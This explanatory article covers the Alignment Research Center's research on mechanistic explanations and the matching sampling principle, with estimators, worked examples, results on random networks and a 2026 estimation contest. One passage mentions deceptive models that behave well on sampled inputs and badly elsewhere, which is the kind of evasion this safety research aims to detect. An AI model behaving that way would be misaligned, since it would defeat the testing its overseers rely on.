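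The boundary also depends on what we include in the system. When a model uses a calculator, Christiano would take the calculator's accuracy as given. But if we included the calculator's program in the system, we would have to explain why its results are accurate. This choice matters more when a model relies on another AI system. Christiano says that if a model builds a new AI system, ARC's methods don't guarantee that the new system will be safe.

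ARC can no longer classify an awkward fact as an empirical regularity when the system is purely computational, so Matolcsi's most worrying mathematical example becomes more important. A Hadamard matrix is a square table of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. For example, the rows (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, 1, −1, −1), (1, −1, 1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1) form a Hadamard matrix of size 4. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect that these matrices exist for every size divisible by 4, but Matolcsi reports that ARC couldn't find a simple argument for this, even a heuristic one.

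Mathematicians have constructed a Hadamard matrix of every size that is a multiple of 4, up to 664, and chance certainly doesn't explain this. If we treat the pairs of rows as independent, apart from a correction for parity, the expected number of Hadamard matrices is below 1 for every size from 44 upwards, and about 10^−133,000 for size 664. Each construction explains why a matrix of that size exists, but no known argument covers all sizes. If Gowers's principle is true, either there is a general reason that nobody has found or the pattern eventually fails. Matolcsi considers this an awkward belief for a safety plan to depend on.

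Dmitry Vaintrob, who helped extend ARC's triangle result to polygons, changed his view in the opposite direction from Matolcsi. After about three months at ARC, he thought its attempt to combine logic and statistics in one theory was a mistake, until a conversation with Aaronson changed his mind. He now argues that if a circuit's surprising behavior comes from manageable properties of its code, the reasons must include both logical and statistical arguments. For example, a circuit might always output 0 because it checks cases of the Riemann hypothesis and the hypothesis is true, or because only a few of its input bits affect the output.

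Vaintrob still rejects the most ambitious version of the idea. He expects that, because of Gödel's theorems, some surprising behavior in any sufficiently general class of circuits will have no explanation, and that cryptography will hide the reasons for other behavior. Cryptography affects whether anyone can find an explanation more than whether one exists. Gödel's theorems do threaten a claim about all circuits, but they have little bearing on the networks people train. Vaintrob compares this to the study of equations in whole numbers, where some cases are undecidable but mathematicians still make progress on the ones they care about. He would like ARC to spend less effort on universal claims and more on particular systems.

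So far, there is little evidence from trained networks either way. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), a paper from ARC, reports success with a simple type of network, but only before training, when the weights are random. In the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says that ARC can't yet fully explain even the simplest trained networks, and that doing so for AlgZoo, its collection of tiny networks trained on algorithmic tasks, would be a huge milestone. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers obsolete, while Matolcsi puts the chance close to zero.

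## The matching sampling principle: from checking explanations to using them

Since 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has worked mainly on a claim about estimators instead of verifiers. A verifier only accepts or rejects an explanation, whereas an estimator uses it to calculate a number, such as how often a network fails. ARC calls the claim the matching sampling principle (MSP), because the estimator must be at least as accurate as random sampling using the same amount of computation.

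ARC wants such estimates so that it can train models to avoid rare disasters. Suppose a "catastrophe detector" outputs 1 when a model does something catastrophic and 0 otherwise. Training could reduce the detector's average output, but only if somebody can estimate that average when catastrophes are extremely rare. In ARC's example, the detector outputs 1 only if three conditions all hold, and each has a one-in-a-million probability. Someone who knew from the model's structure that the conditions were independent could estimate each probability separately, using about 3 million samples in total, and multiply the results to get 10⁻¹⁸. Without knowing this, they would need about 10¹⁸ samples to see a single catastrophe.

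### Stating the principle

An architecture M is a family of networks, or other programs, that differ only in their parameters θ. Given an input x, the network outputs a number M_θ(x), and the task is to estimate its average over random inputs. Sampling does this by running the network on 1/ε² random inputs, which gives an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the output.

In ARC's first version of the MSP, every architecture has an estimator G with the following property. For all parameters θ, there is an advice string π, no longer than a fixed multiple of the length of θ, such that for every tolerance ε > 0:

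- G takes no more time than a fixed multiple of 1/ε² runs of the network.
- G's squared error is at most ε² times the variance of M_θ(x).
- G is mechanistic.

The advice can depend on the network but not on ε, so the same π has to support both quick, rough estimates and slow, precise ones. If ε is 0.01, G has time for about 10,000 runs. For a network that outputs 0 and 1 equally often, the variance is 1/4, so G's estimate must be within 0.005 of the true average.

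Sampling itself meets the limits on time and error, at least on average over its random choices, so the principle would be almost trivial without the requirement that G be mechanistic.

### What "mechanistic" means

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Roughly, a mechanistic estimator deduces the average from the network's structure, while sampling infers it from examples. Suppose G has found no structure in a network with 100 input bits and starts from an estimate of 0. It then runs the network on 100 inputs, and the output is 1 every time. A sampler would estimate the average as 1. ARC says that G should estimate 100/2¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻²⁹, because it has checked only 100 of the 2¹⁰⁰ inputs. If the network really does always output 1, ARC believes there is a short explanation, but G can't estimate 1 until it is given that explanation.

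Mike Winer, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, describes the rule as never assuming that behavior you haven't seen resembles behavior you have seen. The rule also applies to the parts of a network. If two neurons are correlated on a hundred samples, G can't treat them as correlated in general. Winer hopes the rule will help with deceptive models, which might behave well on every sample and badly on other inputs.

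One of his examples comes from number theory. Let λ(i) be +1 if i has an even number of prime factors, counting repetitions, and −1 if it has an odd number. The task is to estimate λ's average over the numbers up to 2³⁰, or about a billion. If someone checks a million numbers and finds 1,000 more +1s than −1s, sampling gives an estimate of 0.001. Winer's mechanistic estimator starts from 0, on the presumption that the two values are equally common and that different numbers are unrelated. The same million checks move its estimate only to 1,000/2³⁰, or about 0.000001.

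If the presumption is right, the true average should be around 0.00003 from zero, so the mechanistic estimate is much better than the sampler's. If the presumption is wrong, the mechanistic estimate could be very inaccurate, and ARC claims that some advice would then correct it. The estimator may also choose at random which numbers to check, but it can't treat them as representative.

### The advice could simply state the answer

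ARC itself points out a flaw in the first version of the MSP. Because π can contain the average, G might only have to copy it. For a circuit with 100 input bits and one output bit, the exact average can be written in only 101 bits.

ARC's solution is to split the input into a context c and a remainder x. G now has to estimate the average over x for a randomly chosen c, and its error counts on average over c:

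E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))].

Here E_c and E_x are averages over c and x, and Var_x is the variance over x. For example, the program could play out a game of backgammon, with c as the starting position and x as the dice rolls. G would have to estimate the chance of winning from a random position. If c has 50 bits, there are about 10¹⁵ averages to estimate, while a network with a billion 16-bit parameters takes only 16 billion bits to describe. The advice is too short to list the answers, so it has to contain something more general. (If c had only ten bits, π could still list all 1,024 answers.)

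ARC doesn't require G to be accurate for every context c, because c might itself be a program that the network runs. π can't depend on c, so if ARC did require this, G would have to predict the behavior of the worst possible program without any advice about it.

### Why a circuit might output 1 on 49% of inputs

To show how G could match sampling without relying on samples, the Alignment Research Center considers a circuit with 100 input bits. Mean propagation, which works gate by gate and treats bits as independent, gives an average output of 0.5, but the true average is about 0.49. Ten thousand samples are enough to detect the difference, since their average is typically within 0.005 of the true value.

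If the outputs for all 2¹⁰⁰ inputs were independent coin tosses, a discrepancy of 0.01 would be about 2 × 10¹³ standard deviations. By the no-coincidence principle, there must be a reason for it. ARC describes two possibilities.

Mean propagation can be wrong when several gates use the same inputs, because the gates are then correlated. For (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃), it gives 1/16, but the true probability is 1/8 because x₂ appears twice. The advice can include such correlations, and G can then correct its estimate without running the circuit on any input.

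The other possibility is that only ten of the input bits affect the output. There are then just 1,024 cases, and the circuit happens to output 1 in about 502 of them. The number of heads in 1,024 coin tosses has a standard deviation of 16, so falling ten short of 512 is ordinary. The advice should identify the ten bits, but it doesn't need to explain the 49%, because there is no reason for it. G can find the exact figure by trying all 1,024 settings.

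If G has time for only 512 runs, it should try 512 of the settings and assume the rest average 1/2. Its expected squared error is then a quarter that of 512 random samples. This is G's smallest advantage on this circuit. With time for only ten runs, its expected squared error would be about a hundredth of the sampler's. Because the gain can be modest even when G uses the circuit's structure, ARC claims only that G can match sampling in the general case. ARC hopes G will do far better on trained networks, which have much more structure.

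This example generalizes to an argument for the MSP. Suppose G treats everything π doesn't mention as random. If G's error is far larger than would be expected by chance, the error is an outrageous coincidence, so there must be more structure to add to π. Once π describes all the structure, the remaining error is due to ordinary chance, and G can reduce it by checking cases directly.

The argument is incomplete because the no-coincidence principle guarantees that a reason exists, but not that G can use it in the time allowed. An explanation might reduce the problem to a calculation that takes much longer than sampling. So the MSP also requires that explanations be efficient to use.

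### Comparison with the reversible-circuit conjecture

| | Reversible-circuit conjecture | MSP | "Train and explain" MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Accept or reject | A number | A number |
| Time allowed | Polynomial | About 1/ε² runs of the network | About 1/ε² runs of the network |
| Limit on the advice | Polynomial length | Length proportional to θ | Must take no longer to find than training, up to a constant |
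| Misleading advice | Must fail for 99% of random circuits | No requirement | No requirement |

The MSP is more demanding because it covers every architecture and any average, and its limits on time and advice are much tighter. One possible architecture is a universal Turing machine that runs θ as a program for up to a million steps. An estimator that worked for this architecture would also work for every other one, because θ could contain a description of the network.

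But the MSP is a much weaker requirement for rare events. Consider the proportion of inputs ending in n zeros whose outputs also end in n zeros. It is exactly 0 for a circuit with property P and about 2⁻ⁿ for a typical circuit. An estimator that always outputs 0 is exactly right for circuits with P, and its squared error on typical circuits is about 2⁻²ⁿ. The MSP permits a squared error of about ε² × 2⁻ⁿ, so outputting 0 is good enough until 1/ε² exceeds 2ⁿ, which is about 10³⁰ runs for n = 100. Below this limit, G can satisfy the MSP without distinguishing circuits that have P from those that don't.

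The same calculation shows why matching sampling wouldn't be enough to prevent rare catastrophes. If a catastrophe is too rare to appear in the samples, sampling also gives an estimate of 0. ARC needs an estimator that does much better than sampling in practice.

Even when G has more time, π can just be a statement that the circuit has P, because ARC allows the estimator to trust its advice. The verifier in the circuit conjecture, by contrast, must reject every possible π for 99% of random circuits. So neither the conjecture nor the MSP seems to imply the other. One exceptional family of circuits, for example, could refute the conjecture but not the MSP.

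### Could we just remove the randomness?

Computer scientists have studied a similar question for decades. BPP is the class of yes-or-no questions that an efficient program can answer by tossing coins, with a chance of error of at most 1/3 on every instance. Most complexity theorists expect that BPP equals P, the class of yes-or-no questions that an efficient program can answer without coins. In 1997, Russell Impagliazzo and Avi Wigderson proved this assuming that some problems solvable in exponential time require exponentially large circuits.

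Their method uses a generator that expands a short seed into a long string that no small circuit can tell from a random one. There are few enough seeds that a program can try them all, run the circuit on each resulting string, and average the outputs. This gives a good estimate without randomness.

However, the result is still sampling, because it treats the tested strings as representative. ARC's rule of thumb is that a mechanistic estimator shouldn't use random or pseudorandom samples in this way. So proving that BPP equals P would not establish the MSP.

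Even the context doesn't prevent this kind of shortcut. On average, a random list of 1/ε² values of x satisfies the MSP's limit on error across all contexts, so at least one list must satisfy it. The advice could contain that list, and G could run the network on it for any context it receives. If each x takes 10,000 bits, the 16 billion bits that describe a billion-parameter network can hold 1.6 million inputs. This method uses no randomness but explains nothing, so only the informal ban on sampling rules it out.

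ARC claims more broadly that a mechanistic method can match any estimation procedure, including clever forms of sampling, if it is given an account of how the network's parameters came about. The intuition, according to *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, is that choosing cases deliberately should always work at least as well as checking them blindly. This is plausible when finding the right cases takes little computation, but no one has proved that it always takes little enough.

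### Building the advice during training

The MSP as stated above claims only that suitable advice exists. The Alignment Research Center also has a "train and explain" version, which requires an algorithm that finds the advice. A training algorithm T turns a random seed s into the parameters θ. An explaining algorithm E takes the same seed and produces the advice π in at most a fixed multiple of T's running time. In this version, the limit on G's error applies to the average over both seeds and contexts.

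Watching the training can help E. Suppose, for example, that T picks two large primes and stores only their product in the network. Anyone who sees only the finished network would have to factor the product to find the primes, which may be infeasible. But E can follow T's calculation and write down the primes as soon as T picks them.

Obfuscated weights raise the same problem, so Winer thinks ARC has to record new structure as training adds it to the network. If E took exactly as long as T, training would cost twice as much, which ARC considers a small expense for avoiding a catastrophe.

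The original MSP is the special case in which neither T nor E has a time limit, so T can pick the worst parameters and E the best advice. ARC believes that whatever time limit we place on T, some E can succeed under the same limit. This is close to Christiano's second bet, that explaining a phenomenon isn't much harder than finding it.

The belief is most convincing when training builds structure gradually. Suppose instead that T tries random weights until a network passes a test. The network may work because of an intricate mechanism, but T never constructed that mechanism or calculated anything about it. E can report how T chose the weights, but it may have to search separately for the mechanism, and nobody has shown that this search would be as fast as the training.

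### Advice as a series of programs

Winer's best guess is that the advice should describe structure through some kind of compression, such as the series of ever longer and faster programs he suggests for AlphaZero.

Programs that test whether a number below a million is prime are a simple example of such a series. The shortest program divides the number by everything from 2 to 1,000, which takes up to 999 divisions. A longer program could store the 168 primes below 1,000 and divide only by those. A full table of the million answers would be much longer but need no divisions. Someone with limited time could use whichever program was fast enough.

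Winer also draws on the concept of sophistication. The shortest program that prints a random string is about as long as the string, even though the only important thing about the string is that it's random. Sophistication leaves out this randomness and measures only how long a description is needed to specify a set in which the string is typical.

For example, a reversible circuit with a flipped wire is very unusual among all circuits, but it may be typical of circuits in which that wire is flipped. If π identifies the wire, G can treat the rest of the circuit as random. Winer hopes to view every unusual network as a typical member of some other class in this way, so that methods for random networks would work on it.

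ARC has proposed a similar plan for the MSP. ARC would first build an estimator for parameters that no shorter program can quickly generate. For all other parameters, π would be a shorter program that quickly generates them, and G would analyze that program instead of the parameters. ARC doesn't know whether anyone could find the shorter program while the network trains.

### Results for random problems

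ARC's first success was on a geometry problem. Each of k random vectors divides space into two halves, and the task is to estimate the chance that a random direction lies on the vector's side for all k vectors. Treating the halves as independent gives 2⁻ᵏ, but the true chance depends on the angles between the vectors. For two vectors, it is 25% at 90 degrees and about 28% at 80 degrees.

ARC's algorithm considers one vector at a time and represents the combined condition by a polynomial, using more terms if it has more time. According to ARC, this is at least as accurate as sampling. ARC has adapted the method to estimate how often random settings satisfy a random formula, and the permanents of random tables of 1s and −1s. It later described fairly general methods for averages of random products, a class that includes several such problems.

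The best-documented result concerns random multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), in which each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values and then applies a fixed function such as ReLU. The inputs follow a Gaussian distribution, and so do the sums in the first layer. With ARC's choice of random weights, these sums have a standard deviation of about √2. ReLU replaces negative sums with zero, so we can calculate that the average first-layer output is √2/√(2π), or about 0.56, without running the network on any inputs.

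In later layers, the sums are no longer exactly Gaussian. ARC's method, cumulant propagation, tracks the means, the correlations between pairs, and higher-order quantities that measure how far the values depart from a Gaussian distribution. It calculates these layer by layer until it reaches the output.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* proves that, for a network of width n, the method can reach a squared error of order ε² in about n/ε² steps, compared with about n²/ε² for sampling. The theorem holds as n grows, for networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions instead of ReLU. It covers squared errors of order 1/n² or smaller, down to any fixed power of 1/n.

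ARC also tested ReLU networks with 256 units per layer. For the same amount of computation, the best versions had about a thousandth of the sampler's squared error with two hidden layers, and between a hundredth and a tenth with four. With eight layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* leaves open whether any mechanistic method can match sampling when networks are very deep or narrow.

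The results for rare events are closer to what ARC needs. In one test, ARC's method estimated how often a value in a four-layer network exceeded a threshold. It used about as much computation as 5,695 random samples, and its typical error stayed below 30% even for events with a probability of about one in 570,000. With the same computation, random sampling would usually estimate the probability of such events as zero.

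### The 2026 estimation contest

In 2026, ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd launched a contest to improve on these methods. Entrants receive the weights of random ReLU networks and have to estimate the networks' average outputs with limited computation. They can use any method, including sampling, although ARC expects the best possible methods to be mechanistic.

The first phase used networks with 32 layers of 256 units each. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the most successful methods tended to be variations of sampling. According to *A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey of the published entries, the gain from ARC's third-order method fell from 46-fold with four layers to 1.3-fold with 32. The approximation makes a small error at every layer, and these errors accumulate. The MSP applies to these networks, but nobody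 has published a method that satisfies it. This doesn't refute the principle, since a better mechanistic method may exist.

For the second phase, the organizers chose networks with 1,024 units per layer and only 16 layers to make methods like ARC's more competitive. The budget is enough to run each network on about 65,000 inputs. *Everything we tried*, by 504aldo, describes an entry that extends cumulant propagation and ranked around tenth in September. By the entrant's own figures, it scored about 200 times better than sampling. Entries close on 17 October 2026, so these results aren't final.

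The entry also relies on a table of 16 constants that 504aldo fitted to eight example networks. Using these constants on other networks assumes that those networks resemble the eight. The assumption is reasonable when all the networks are random draws from the same distribution, but it wouldn't be safe for a trained network that might have unusual structure.

### Why random networks hardly test the principle

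In ARC's results for random networks, G needs no advice because ARC treats the random weights as the context c. This leaves θ empty, so there is nothing for π to explain. G only has to be accurate on average over the weights, so it can do badly on the rare networks with unusual structure. The results therefore show that mechanistic estimates can beat sampling when there is little structure to find, but they are little evidence that learned structure always has a short explanation.

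The Alignment Research Center (ARC) regards random networks as a first step. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* describes estimation for trained networks as challenging "even for tiny models". ARC plans to start with an estimator for the random initial weights and work out how to update it after each training step.

In an early attempt to use the method for training, ARC trained a network with eight units per layer to imitate a random one with 16, using mechanistic estimates of the error instead of samples. This worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. One likely reason is that the method has good guarantees only for random weights, and the weights stop being random as the network learns.

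ARC's most relevant work is on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where the weights into that layer are random and training changes only the weights after it. The trained weights can give high-order correlations a large effect on the output, so G can't ignore those correlations as it does in random networks. In ARC's approach, π lists the coefficients of a polynomial that approximates the network. ARC believes that E can learn these coefficients during training, and that π can hold all the coefficients G needs as long as 1/ε² is smaller than the width of the hidden layer.

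G then has to sum an infinite series built from the coefficients. In 2025, ARC reported that it could approximate the sum by brute force if the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input, but was still looking for an efficient method in other cases. Even a complete solution would cover only a narrow class of trained networks.

In 2026, Winer wrote that ARC didn't fully understand "a single non-trivial problem of this type", meaning one where the estimator has to use advice about structure. He thinks finding good examples in simple models of computation would be a major advance, and that continued failure to find any would be a serious warning sign.

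Random recurrent networks might be such an example. They apply the same weights at every step and can carry out any computation, so ARC expects interesting structure to arise by chance much more often than in random MLPs. An estimator for them might have to handle that structure even though the networks are untrained.
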